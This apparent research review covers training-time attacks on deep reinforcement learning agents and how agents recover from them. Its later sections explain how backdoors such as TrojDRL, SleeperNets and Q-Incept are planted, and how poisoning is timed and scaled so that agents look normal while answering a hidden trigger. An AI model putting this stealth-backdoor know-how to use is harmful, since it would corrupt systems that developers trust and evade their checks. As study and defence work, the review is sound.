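Behzadan and Munir call the lowest point of the training curve a "phase transition" point, but "minimum" or "turning point" would describe it better. It is the moment when the score stops falling and starts to rise, whereas a phase transition in physics is a sudden change in how a system behaves when some quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes at 0 °C.

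The term would fit if agents recovered at every p below some critical value and failed at every p above it. To show this, researchers would need results at many closely spaced values of p. If the final Pong scores at p = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 were 15, 3 and −10, for example, recovery would decline gradually, without a transition. Researchers would also need longer runs. If agents at p = 0.8 recovered after ten times as many steps, the boundary would depend on the length of training as well as on the attack. Behzadan and Munir leave the relationship between the turning point and the attack probability to future research, and the CartPole runs did not determine it.

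### An agent that recovered with every frame perturbed

The strongest evidence against a general limit at one half comes from an experiment by Kos and Song that predates the claim. They first trained an A3C agent to play Pong as well as possible on clean frames. They then continued training it while adding either random noise or an FGSM perturbation to every frame, so p = 1. Once the agent was playing well again, they froze its weights and tested it against FGSM perturbations of several sizes.

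The FGSM training used perturbations of 0.001 and 0.005, and the tests used 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. An agent trained on strong enough perturbations also withstood much larger or smaller ones. Training on random noise also gave some protection against FGSM, though perhaps less.

The agent was still sensitive to small changes in its input. Kos and Song took a single frame, altered it step by step in two directions and recorded which action the agent chose for each version. Before the extra training, the alterations that led to the same action formed small regions, with abrupt changes of action between them. Afterwards the regions looked even more fragmented. The agent had apparently learned to handle the kind of perturbation it had met, and Kos and Song warn that slower, more thorough attacks might still fool it.

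This was a preliminary experiment on one game. Because Kos and Song froze the agent only after it had regained a good score, the result shows that recovery at p = 1 is possible, but not how long it usually takes or how often it fails.

### The closest later tests

No one appears to have independently replicated the 2017 experiment, and no paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat it with a newer algorithm. Several studies have trained agents on perturbed observations for other reasons, usually to make the agents robust, and some of their results are relevant to recovery.

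Zhang, Chen and colleagues come closest to answering this question. As a baseline for their own defence, they trained DQNs under attack on half of all frames, which is also the supposed limit, with a perturbation size of 1/255. Tested on clean frames, these agents did worse than ordinary ones but did not fail completely. They scored 10.1 instead of 21.0 in Pong, 25.4 instead of 34.0 in Freeway and 1,126 instead of 1,308 in Bank Heist.

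The agents then faced projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack that applies FGSM in several small steps and recalculates the direction each time. With ten steps per frame and the same perturbation size as before, PGD reduced the Pong score to −21 and the Freeway score to 0. Agents with no special training got the same scores, so what these agents had learned about perturbed frames did not help.

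The same paper reports much worse results for PPO on simulated robots. In Hopper, agents scored 3,168 after ordinary training, 174 when half the training steps were attacked and 6 when every step was attacked. The pattern was similar for a two-legged walker and a humanoid. These scores show that attacking half of all steps can ruin an agent, but they were measured only after training, so they don't show whether performance ever fell and partly recovered along the way.

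Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, attacked DQNs during training with perturbations of 0.004 that strengthened the agent's preference for the action it already favoured, rather than weakening it. This was meant to make training seem successful, so that the agent would fail once the perturbations stopped. In Pong the attack did no harm, and the agent scored 20.5 on clean frames, compared with 20.2 for an agent trained without an attack. In Freeway, the score dropped from 33.0 to 21.7. The attacked agents resisted a test-time attack somewhat better than ordinary DQNs.

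In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) took a SAC agent that had already learned HalfCheetah and trained it for another 30 million steps under an attack related to FGSM. Agents trained with perturbations of one fixed size became robust to that size, but not to much smaller or larger ones. This conflicts with Kos and Song's finding that robustness carries over to other sizes. Agents trained with randomly varied sizes were robust to a wider range of sizes.

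*Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test environments, includes an experiment in which PPO controls a four-legged robot under attacks of different frequencies. More frequent attacks lowered performance more. This suggests that p matters, but the experiment does not show whether an agent would regain its performance during a longer run.

| Study | Agent and task | Share of steps attacked | Outcome |
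|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir | DQN, Breakout and Pong | 20%, 40% | Recovered |
| Behzadan and Munir | DQN, Breakout and Pong | 80%, 100% | Did not recover in the run |
| Behzadan and Hsu | DQN, CartPole | 20%, 40% | Recovered |
| Behzadan and Hsu | DQN, CartPole | 80%, 100% | Did not recover in the run |
| Kos and Song | A3C, Pong | 100% | Recovered |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | DQN, Pong | 50% | Half the usual score on clean frames |
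| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | PPO, Hopper | 50%, 100% | Almost no score, even on clean data |
| Schott and colleagues | SAC, HalfCheetah | 100% | Became robust to the size used in training |

### Why the outcomes differ

The outcome depends on more than the share of corrupted steps. Kos and Song's agent recovered with 100% of steps corrupted, while the PPO agents learned almost nothing with 50% corrupted.

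Attack strength may explain part of the difference. Kos and Song used slightly larger perturbations than Behzadan and Munir (0.005 compared with 0.004), but Kos and Song's agent saw frames of 42 × 42 pixels, or 1,764 inputs, while a standard DQN has 28,224. Goodfellow and colleagues estimate that the effect of an FGSM perturbation grows with the number of inputs. Multiplying perturbation size by number of inputs gives 113 for the DQN and 8.8 for Kos and Song's agent, so the attack on the DQN would be about 13 times as strong if the average weights were equal. Networks with more inputs often have smaller weights, so the true ratio is probably lower.

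The learning algorithm is another possible explanation. A DQN's target combines one true reward with an estimate of future rewards, which a perturbed frame can falsify. A3C adds up the true rewards from several steps before it relies on an estimate, so false estimates have less influence. It also learns only from new experience, so it never trains on perturbations aimed at an earlier version of its policy.

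A comparison of agents that had finished training seems to point the same way. In *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), an attacker could force a CartPole agent to take its worst action at up to five steps per episode. Out of a possible 500 points, the DQN agent lost about 463, the PPO agent 268 and an agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, 224. But the DQN agent had trained for 100,000 steps, the A2C agent for 500,000 and the PPO agent for a million, so the ranking may reflect the amount of training. PPO failed badly in the tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, so policy-gradient methods are not safe in general.

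Recovery also depends on which parts of the agent receive the false observations. In the experiment by Schott and colleagues, only the policy received perturbed observations, while the network that estimated the value of its actions learned from clean ones. The agent could therefore learn how to act on perturbed observations without learning false values. The 2017 DQNs lacked this protection because a single network both chose the actions and estimated their values.

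Clean values alone are not enough. Venkatesh and colleagues also kept perturbed observations out of the learning target, but under attack their agents did only about as well as agents with standard training. Their agents had learned correct values for the true states, but not what a perturbed observation meant.

In some tasks, no agent can fully recover. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent that must cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides the agent's position only while it is on the bridge, the agent cannot cross safely, however long it trains. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make the same point with a problem that has three states and two actions. Without an attack, the best policy is worth 100. An attacker who can make any state look like any other reduces that policy's value to 0. An agent that ignores its observations and acts at random still gets 50, but no policy can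 get back to 100 under the attack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a DQN that scored a perfect 21 at Pong while PGD perturbed every frame by up to 1/255. Their defence penalises a network for changing its preferred action on slightly altered frames. A DQN can therefore represent a policy that copes with a contiguous attack of about the strength used in 2017. Behzadan and Munir report only that their agents at p = 0.8 and 1.0 failed to recover within the span of the experiments. Kos and Song kept training until their agent played well, and Schott and colleagues trained theirs for 30 million steps. Longer runs at high p would show whether the DQNs needed more time or whether ordinary Q-learning cannot reach such a policy from corrupted data.

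## What happens after the corruption stops?

When an attack ends, the agent receives true rewards and observations again, but its stored data, estimates and weights are still wrong. A single false estimate may disappear within a few hundred steps, but an agent that has stopped exploring may never correct it. Most evidence on recovery comes from calculations and from experiments without an attacker. No published study appears to have attacked a deep reinforcement learning agent during training, stopped the attack, and measured how long ordinary training took to restore its score.

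| Where corruption persists | What clears it | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer | New experience displaces the old | As many steps as the buffer holds; never if it keeps everything |
| Value estimates | Clean tries of the affected actions | From hundreds of steps to millions |
| Exploration schedule | Someone raises the exploration rate again | Indefinite otherwise |
| Network weights | Further training, or resetting some layers | Sometimes a few thousand steps after a reset; some networks do not recover without one |
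| Learned world model | Retraining on true transitions | Two episodes in one small grid world, with help from other agents |
| Fixed dataset | Removing or outweighing the false records | Never through further training on the same data |

### Relearning one action

Take again the agent with two actions, worth 1 and 0.5. Suppose an attacker has driven its estimate of the better action down to −1 and then stops. With a learning rate of 0.1, each clean try moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 1, so after n tries it is

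1 − 2 × 0.9ⁿ

The better action's estimate is 0.49 after 13 tries and 0.54 after 14, which puts it ahead again. Until then, the agent prefers the worse action and tries the better one only by chance. At ε = 0.1 this happens on 5% of steps, so 14 tries take about 280 steps, compared with about 2,800 at ε = 0.01.

Recovery takes longer if the agent averages all the rewards it has ever received for an action. After N false rewards of −1 and M true rewards of 1, the average is (M − N)/(M + N), which exceeds 0.5 only when M is more than 3N. After 1,000 poisoned tries, the agent therefore needs more than 3,000 clean ones, which take about 60,000 steps at ε = 0.1 and 600,000 at ε = 0.01.

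In tasks with many states, errors also persist because each state's value is learned partly from the values of other states. Suppose an attack has lowered every value in one region of a game by the same amount, and the agent stays in that region. Once the attack stops, the rewards are correct, but the value of the next state is still too low, so the learning target corrects only a small part of the error. Each round of updates to all the values multiplies the error by 1 − α(1 − γ), where α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.999, and the error takes about 690 rounds to halve. If the values depended only on immediate rewards, it would take about 7 rounds. An equal error throughout the region does not change which action looks best there, but it can discourage the agent from entering the region.

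### Old poison in the replay buffer

A replay buffer that holds 50,000 steps discards its last poisoned transition 50,000 steps after the attack ends. The original DQN updates its network once every four steps with batches of 32, so it draws each transition about eight times on average before discarding it. If the attack had filled the whole buffer with poisoned transitions, half of them would remain after 25,000 steps, and the agent would draw poisoned transitions about 200,000 times after the attack stopped.

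A buffer like this can matter more than the learning rate. Suppose the two-action agent learns from one, and its estimates follow the average reward stored for each action. When the attack ends, every stored reward for the better action is −1. The average passes 0.5 only when three-quarters of those rewards are clean, which takes 37,500 steps if the agent tries the action equally often during and after the attack. Without a buffer, the same agent needed 280 steps at ε = 0.1.

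In Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole experiments, clean experience left over from before the attack kept the score up early in the attack. They did not test whether poisoned experience left over from the attack keeps the score down after it ends.

Some agents store every transition in their replay buffer, so new experience dilutes the poisoned data but never removes it. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) used versions of SAC and SPR (a method for Atari games) that do this. After 100,000 poisoned steps, such an agent needs 900,000 clean ones to bring the poisoned share of the buffer down to 10%.

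An operator who knows when the attack took place can immediately delete the affected transitions from the replay buffer. Deleting the whole buffer also works, but leaves the agent with little to learn from at first. PPO and A3C have no replay buffer to clear.

### How a temporary attack can do permanent damage

According to convergence theory, Q-learning with a table of values recovers from any attack that ends, because it converges from any starting values, including those an attacker has left behind. This holds only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rates do not shrink too fast. Practical training schedules often break these conditions.

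If ε falls during training, recovery takes longer the later the attack ends, even if the damage is the same. Suppose ε is 1,000/t, where t is the number of steps so far. If the attack on the two-action agent ends at step 10,000, ε is 0.1 and the 14 clean tries take about 280 steps. If the attack ends at step 100,000, ε is 0.01 and they take about 2,800 steps.

A falling learning rate slows recovery further. If an agent averages all the rewards it has received for an action, its learning rate on the nth try is 1/n, so each new reward changes the estimate less. After 1,000 poisoned tries, the agent needs 3,000 clean ones to recover. Under this exploration schedule, an agent attacked until step 10,000 would not complete those tries until about step 4 million. If ε reaches zero, as it did for some of the agents that Majadas and colleagues trained, the agent never tries the action again.

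*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) shows how a very short attack can permanently affect a bandit algorithm called active arm elimination. The algorithm tries all the actions in turn and keeps a margin of error around each one's average reward. When one action's average falls below another's by more than their combined margins, the algorithm drops the lower one for good. An attacker can make it drop the best action by corrupting only the first few steps, a number that grows with the logarithm of the training time T.

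For example, suppose T is a million, the margin after n tries is √(ln T / n), and an attacker changes every reward for the better action from 1 to 0. The worse action still earns 0.5. The algorithm drops the better action after 222 tries of each. By then the attacker has falsified 222 rewards, about 0.02% of the million steps, and the agent loses 0.5 on every remaining step.

Lykouris and colleagues give click fraud as a practical example. A bot could repeatedly make searches that trigger a competitor's advertisement and never click on it. If the advertising platform concludes early that the advertisement is unpopular and stops showing it, the bot can stop.

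Lykouris and colleagues also prove that efficient learning creates this weakness. On clean data, a bandit algorithm with very low regret can try the worse of two actions only rarely, so it must go through long periods in which it hardly tries that action. An attacker can corrupt the rewards before such a period to make the best action look like the worse one, and then stop. The algorithm will then hardly try the best action throughout the period. They show that, with a probability that does not shrink as T grows, the resulting loss is at least proportional to the total corruption.

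Permanent exploration protects against this, but it reduces reward even when nobody attacks the agent. If the two-action agent keeps ε at 0.1, it takes the worse action on 5% of steps, which lowers its average reward by 0.025 per step. An operator could instead keep ε low and raise it after discovering an attack.

### Networks that stop learning well

A neural network may fail to recover even when its data are clean and varied. Nikishin and colleagues showed this with a SAC agent that controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The agent collected 100 transitions and then updated its networks on them 100,000 times, instead of the usual one update per step. Ordinary training then resumed, but the agent still had not recovered after almost a million new transitions.

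"The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses the term "primacy bias" for agents' tendency to overfit early experience. In one experiment, a SAC agent trained with nine updates per step performed poorly. A new agent with fresh networks was given the first agent's replay buffer and soon approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

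Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's layers to random values at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. They reset only the last layer for SPR and the whole network for SAC. On a set of robot-control tasks, resets raised SAC's average score over the middle half of runs from 501 to 656. On a task the agent had already mastered, its score dropped after each reset but recovered within a few thousand steps.

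These experiments had no attacker, and all the early data were true, so the idea that poisoned early data could have a similar effect is an inference. False data might do more harm than true data, but few agents would train on them 1,000 times as much as usual. The experiments do show that clean data do not guarantee recovery.

Resets would also need care after an attack. They worked in these experiments because the buffer held true experience, from which the new layers could quickly relearn the task. If the buffer were poisoned, the new layers would learn from the corrupted data again, so it would make sense to remove the poisoned data before resetting the network. Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying the buffer at every reset greatly reduced performance, so that is not a good general solution.

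#### What causes the loss of learning ability?

Later research treats the primacy bias as one form of plasticity loss, a decline in a network's ability to learn new things. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of this research, report that the field has moved away from early overfitting as an explanation. Recent studies look for changes that researchers can measure inside the network:

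- Some units become inactive, or "dormant", and contribute almost nothing to the output.
- The weights grow large, which can make training unstable.
- The network represents different states in nearly the same way, so it struggles to give them different values.

Researchers have not established which of these changes cause the problem and which only accompany it. Frequent updates on the same data seem to make plasticity loss worse, but they are probably not its main cause, since it also occurs in double DQN agents with ordinary settings. The survey also describes a method that scales the network's internal features to a fixed length. With it, agents that had trained heavily on a few early samples performed as well as agents that had not. So overfitting to early data does not have to ruin an agent if its values and gradients stay under control.

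An attack could plausibly cause plasticity loss, in which a network becomes less able to learn from new data. False rewards or next states create large errors, which produce large gradients and can make the weights grow, a change associated with plasticity loss. The start and end of an attack also change the learning targets abruptly, and changing targets are one suspected cause of the loss.

One technique in the survey, plasticity injection, could help an operator find out why an agent has not recovered. It freezes the network's final layers and adds two identical sets of new layers, adding the output of the first set and subtracting the output of the second. These outputs cancel out at first, so the agent's value estimates stay the same, but only the first set can learn. If performance then improves sharply, the old network had lost its ability to learn. If not, the problem is more likely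 to be the data or exploration.

### Does early or late corruption do more damage?

The closest controlled test of corruption that stops comes from image classification. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) started training a network with every image labelled wrongly. They corrected some of the labels after each pass through the data, until all were right after 1,000 passes, and then trained for another 1,500. The network classified its training images almost as well as one trained only on correct labels, but it did clearly worse on new images, and its accuracy on them had stopped improving.

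In another experiment, Igl and colleagues trained networks for 700 passes on altered data, then switched abruptly to clean data for another 800. They varied how much of the early data they altered, and measured how useful the network's early features were for the real task. Final accuracy dropped markedly when these features were fairly useful but not ideal, while nearly useless features did little lasting harm. Igl and colleagues suggest that a network builds on old features if they are good enough and otherwise learns new ones.

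If poisoned agents behave the same way, a partial attack could leave more lasting damage than one that makes the early data worthless. The damage might also be hard to notice, because an agent that trains and plays on the same Atari game could regain its score and show the harm only in new levels or situations.

Igl and colleagues repaired their image classifiers by training a fresh network to copy the old one's answers on the training images. The fresh network was as accurate on unseen images as one that had only had clean training. A similar method improved PPO's performance on several games, but those agents had not been attacked. With a poisoned agent, this repair would have to wait until the agent was behaving well again, because the fresh network would also copy its mistakes.

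*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) compares early and late attacks on an image classifier trained by federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data. The attacks targeted one class of images. When the attackers poisoned only the first 120 rounds, later clean training corrected the damage. Late attacks did more harm to the model published after round 200, but an attack needs several rounds to take effect, so one that starts just before the end is also weak.

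The study attributes these results to "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of a network to lose what it learned earlier when it trains on something new. This seems to conflict with the lasting damage that Igl and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the federated attack affected only one class, so the network could still learn good features from the rest of the data, whereas the first experiment by Igl and colleagues started with all the labels wrong.

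Neither result settles the question for reinforcement learning. An image classifier receives the corrected labels whatever it has learned, but an agent that avoids an action receives no true rewards for that action. Early attacks could therefore do more lasting harm to agents than to classifiers. Late attacks leave less time for recovery, and they may come when the agent has almost stopped exploring.

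Direct evidence from reinforcement learning is scarce. Han and colleagues attacked the first three steps of each episode throughout training, and Behzadan and Munir tested on clean frames without further learning. In *SleeperNets* (2024), an attack that plants backdoors, the attacker poisons fewer steps once the agent has learned the backdoor. On Breakout, the poisoning rate fell to 0.001% of steps. This suggests that a learned backdoor persists with little further poisoning, but the attack never stopped completely.

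### Agents that learn a model of the world

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and use it to plan. A corrupted world model can make an agent plan badly even when its rewards and current observations are accurate. The agent can correct the model by comparing predictions with real outcomes, but only for situations it encounters. If the model wrongly predicts that a route is dangerous, the agent may avoid the route and never discover the mistake.

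*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested an attack on agents whose world models had already trained on a million clean transitions. The developer then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 new transitions, and the attacker could falsify the next state in 10% of them. The attacker first searched for a model that would produce bad plans while its predictions stayed close to reality, then chose false next states that would push the victim's model toward that one during ordinary training.

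In a task where a simulated dog learns to run, the planned attack reduced the average return from 637 to 478, while a version that steered the model towards random distortions reduced it only to 607. In a task where a robot arm pushes an object, the random version was stronger. It reduced the return from 1,784 to 1,476, while the planned attack reduced it to 1,641.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether more clean data would weaken the attack. They kept 500 poisoned transitions and increased the size of the fine-tuning dataset for a simulated walking humanoid:

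| Transitions in the dataset | Poisoned share | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 521 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 540 |
| 15,000 | 3.3% | 550 |
| 20,000 | 2.5% | 607 |
| 25,000 | 2% | 679 |
| Clean data only | 0% | 866 |

Five times as much data repaired less than half of the loss. Returns under attack varied widely between episodes, with standard deviations of 234 to 348, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also mixed clean and poisoned data in a single round of training, so it does not show what would happen if the developer continued to train the poisoned model on clean data alone.

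Finding and removing the false transitions may be difficult. One detector in the study looked for unusually large gaps between the model's predictions and the recorded next states. On the pushing task it flagged 8% of poisoned trajectories and 6% of clean ones, so it barely distinguished between them. A defence that discarded the most surprising transitions lowered the return on the humanoid task from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the attack caused the defence to discard clean data. A developer who knows when the attack occurred might do better to discard everything from that period.

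#### Recovery with help from other agents

Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to a direct test of recovery after an attack. (This is not the Xu group that studied reward poisoning.) In their setting, an attacker changes the dynamics of the training environment, for example the friction of a surface, and the agent later has to work in the true environment. They point out that very few studies of training-time attacks look at recovery, and they propose a method with three stages:

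1. **Preparation.** Several agents train in environments with the same basic structure and contribute to a shared model of the dynamics. A central server looks for initial weights that will produce accurate predictions after a small update on local data. This technique is called meta-learning.
2. **Diagnosis.** Before deployment, the poisoned agent downloads these weights, collects a few episodes in the true environment and fine-tunes the model on them.
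3. **Recovery.** The agent uses the model to generate imagined experience and improves its policy with it, or plans its actions directly with the model.

One experiment used a 5 × 5 grid representing hilly ground, where the difference in height between squares affects whether a move succeeds. The attacker changed the heights during training. A poisoned agent using a model shared among ten agents regained good performance after two episodes in the true environment. An agent that learned a model on its own from the same amount of data did not recover.

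The method still worked when the attacker had poisoned half of the ten agents, and it lost only a little speed and performance when all ten were poisoned. A simpler version that averaged the agents' updates without meta-learning failed completely when all ten were poisoned. The server can learn from poisoned environments because each one still follows the same kind of rules. Meta-learning prepares the model to adapt to new sets of heights, even ones no agent met in training.

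In CartPole, the agents trained with one pole length and then had to balance poles of other lengths. After at most ten episodes, agents with the shared model scored close to the maximum of 500. Agents that did not plan with a model did worse when they tried to recover alone than when they did not try, because the models they had learned were inaccurate. Agents that planned with a model benefited somewhat from recovering alone, but much less than from sharing.

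Both tasks are small, and the method makes strong assumptions. It needs a group of agents with similar environments, a server that no attacker can compromise, and true data at deployment. It deals with changes to the dynamics, not with false rewards or observations. In these experiments the agent knew the reward function, so it could calculate the correct rewards for its imagined experience, but an attacker who poisoned the rewards would have damaged the information that the method relies on.

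### Why a fixed dataset offers no recovery

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset without interacting with its environment. The attack may end before training begins, but the false records remain in the data. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers datasets that anyone can contribute to, where an attacker only needs to submit some records. A developer who later downloads the dataset may be unable to tell which records are false.

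Further training on the same data cannot correct the mistake. In the two-action example, flipping 40% of the better action's rewards is enough to make the agent prefer the worse one. In a fixed dataset, that share stays at 40% however long the agent trains. As *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, an agent that simply maximises suitably poisoned rewards ends up with the attacker's target policy, which is optimal for those rewards.

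Recovery requires information from outside the dataset, such as a small set of demonstrations that the developer has checked. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish these demonstrations from the rest of the data, and gives more weight to records that resemble them. The checked set partly substitutes for the clean experience that an agent learning online would receive.

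Another option is to continue training in the real environment. This gives the agent fresh data, but the poisoned policy still decides which actions it tries. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that corruption distorts the policy's action probabilities, which makes exploration much less efficient. The paper's method adjusts the probabilities to counteract the distortion. The method must also handle corruption in the new data, so the study does not isolate recovery after an attack.

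Training on clean data afterward may not remove what an agent learned from corrupted data. *BAFFLE* (2022) planted a backdoor by replacing 10% of the experiences in offline datasets with poisoned versions, then fine-tuned the trained agents on the clean experiences it had removed. When the trigger appeared, the agents performed only slightly better than they had before fine-tuning, so the backdoor still worked.

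## Can a little poison hide in an agent that seems to perform normally?

It can. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) poisoned as few as 20,000 of the 80 million steps used to train agents on Atari games, or one step in 4,000. The agents played about as well as unpoisoned ones. But when a small patch appeared in the corner of the screen, they took the attacker's chosen action 99% to 100% of the time, whatever was happening in the game.

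### Two lessons in one network

A backdoor attack gives the agent a second, much simpler task. The attacker adds a trigger to the observation on a small share of training steps and changes the reward so that a chosen target action looks best. The two tasks would interfere little in a table of values, and although they share weights in a neural network, a distinctive trigger lets the network keep them largely separate.

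A developer who watches the agent's score will usually notice nothing. If one step in 4,000 is poisoned, only about a quarter of 1,000-step games contain a poisoned step, and a single odd action seldom changes the result. The score can't show recovery either, because the agent has no lost score to regain. It would look the same if later training halved the agent's response to the trigger. Researchers therefore add the trigger and measure how often the agent takes the target action, called the attack success rate, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

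Kiourti and colleagues also counted how many steps their Breakout agents survived before losing a life:

| Agent | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 613 | 723 |
| Backdoor for one action, strong attacker | 660 | 24 |
| Backdoor for one action, weak attacker | 621 | 26 |
| Backdoor for random actions | 741 | 20 |

Without the trigger, the differences were small compared with the spread between trials. With the trigger, the backdoored agents lasted only about as long as the ball takes to return to the paddle.

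### What the attacker must be able to alter

The strong attacker in *TrojDRL* runs the training on someone else's behalf and can change observations, rewards and actions. The weak attacker has tampered with the environment and can change only observations and rewards. When the trigger is present, both attackers give a fixed reward of +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

*SleeperNets* proves that attacks using fixed rewards can fail, because those rewards don't account for the rewards that follow. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode with no reward. At γ = 0.99, the first action is worth 99. When the trigger appears, the attack gives +1 for the target action and −1 for any other. The first action is still worth 98 (−1 + 99) and the target action only 1, so the agent ignores the trigger.

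The *SleeperNets* attacker instead adjusts each false reward to cancel the value of whatever follows. Only the immediate bonus then counts, and the target action looks best however bad its real consequences are. The attacker changes observations and rewards after an episode ends but before the agent learns from it, when the attacker can see how the episode turned out. The guarantee has two parts:

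- In triggered states, a policy is optimal if and only if it always takes the target action.
- In ordinary states, a policy is optimal under the attack if and only if it is optimal in the original task.

An agent that solved the altered problem perfectly would therefore always respond to the trigger and perform just as well as before when the trigger is absent. This guarantee applies to the best policy, not to what an agent will learn in a given number of steps. It also assumes that triggered observations never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the agent's current policy. In practice, the attacker estimates these values from the finished episode.

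In the *SleeperNets* experiments, PPO agents on six tasks took the target action 100% of the time and earned at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's return. For a version of *TrojDRL* that did not change the agent's actions, the success rate ranged from 57.2% in a motorway-merging task to 99.8% in Breakout. The *SleeperNets* attacker poisoned 0.0006% of steps in a bitcoin-trading task, a smaller share than in Breakout. These figures are averages over three runs, using the better of two reward settings for each attack.

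The weakness of both attacks is the size of their false rewards. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, found false rewards as low as −5 and as high as +6 in the game Q\*bert, where true rewards lie between 0 and 1. A developer could catch these with a range check, or remove much of their effect by clipping rewards.

Their own attack, Q-Incept, stays within the natural range by also falsifying the agent's record of its actions. When the agent has done something that turned out well, the attacker changes the record so that the agent appears to have seen the trigger and taken the target action. The agent then credits the target action with a good outcome that another action produced. This table shows attack success when all three attackers had to keep rewards within the natural range:

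| Task | Steps poisoned | Q-Incept | *SleeperNets* | *TrojDRL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 56% | 23% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| Pac-Man | 0.3% | 100% | 11% | 14% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Robot car | 0.1% | 100% | 87% | 54% |
| Defending a computer network | 1% | 93% | 0.1% | 6% |
| Merging onto a motorway | 10% | 62% | 2% | 1% |

Breakout was easy to poison, probably because standing still for a moment rarely matters in that game. The motorway task was the hardest to poison. Its rewards are never negative, so the attacker could not punish the agent for ignoring the trigger, and a crash ends the episode at once. Raising the poisoning rate did not always help the attacker. In Frogger, *SleeperNets* succeeded 46% of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1% but never at 0.3%.

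Q-Incept's effect on normal play was mixed. Without the trigger, its agents scored 18,381 in Q\*bert, more than agents under the other two attacks, but only 583 in Pac-Man, where the others scored 666 and 671. An attack with a low poisoning rate can still be hard to carry out. Q-Incept requires extensive access, because the attacker must edit the agent's stored experience and train a separate value network.

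### Better triggers and other ways in

Backdoors with hand-picked settings are unreliable. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested *TrojDRL* with various fixed rewards on 38 backdoor designs in six control tasks. *TrojDRL*'s performance varied widely and sometimes collapsed, and no single reward worked for all the designs. In the paper's own method, the attacker monitors the agent's normal score and its response to the trigger, and adjusts the false reward during training.

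In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead optimise when the trigger first appears, which part of the observation it changes and what value it takes. (This is a different Li group from the one that studied false next states.) With PPO, for example, their attack success reached 97.1% in Pendulum and 99.9% in Acrobot, while normal performance stayed close to that of clean agents.

Their work also shows that a backdoor can become visible if poisoning starts too early. When they poisoned a Hopper agent from the start of training, it soon learned to respond to the trigger, but its normal score stayed near zero throughout because learning the easier task kept it from learning the harder one. Both *UNIDOOR* and *TooBadRL* therefore delay the poisoning. Attackers have to take steps like this to keep the return curve normal, since a badly timed attack can visibly reduce the agent's ordinary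 performance.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without touching the training data. Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to do this in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* and test them on six Atari games. In the first, the attacker tampers with a shared software component that stores the agent's experience during training. Any agent trained with that component can acquire the backdoor, even if the developer retrains it from scratch, but retraining with a clean copy of the component should avoid it.

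In the second case, the attacker edits the weights of a trained agent and uploads it to a public repository, where developers may download it. This requires no training data, and the original training records would contain no sign of the edit.

### Fixed triggers on a real robot

Almost all of these results come from simulations, where the attacker controls exactly what the agent sees. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that drives to a goal using a camera and a laser rangefinder. (This is not the Huang group that attacked trained Atari agents in 2017.) The trigger was a printed patch on the floor. They trained the agents in simulation, poisoning 5% of steps, which is 200 times the lowest share in *TrojDRL*.

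Against PPO agents, *SleeperNets* succeeded in only 21.3% of trials and *TrojDRL* in 34.5%. The attacker controls the patch but not the laser readings, and the camera angle and lighting also vary, so the same patch comes with a different overall observation each time.

Huang and colleagues designed an attack that teaches the agent to respond to a range of patches instead of a single one. It succeeded in 83.5% of trials. Without a patch, the robot reached its goal 89.1% of the time, compared with 91.1% for an unpoisoned agent. When they poisoned 15% of steps, the attack's success rate rose to 89.4%, but the robot reached its goal only 81.6% of the time without a patch, which made the backdoor easier to notice.

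The comparison with older attacks isn't entirely fair, because the new method also trains the policy directly towards the attacker's behaviour, which someone who could only poison data couldn't do. A better test is the new method with one fixed patch instead of varied ones. That version succeeded in 43.4% of trials, so varying conditions weaken a fixed trigger considerably but don't make it harmless.

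### Does further clean training remove a backdoor?

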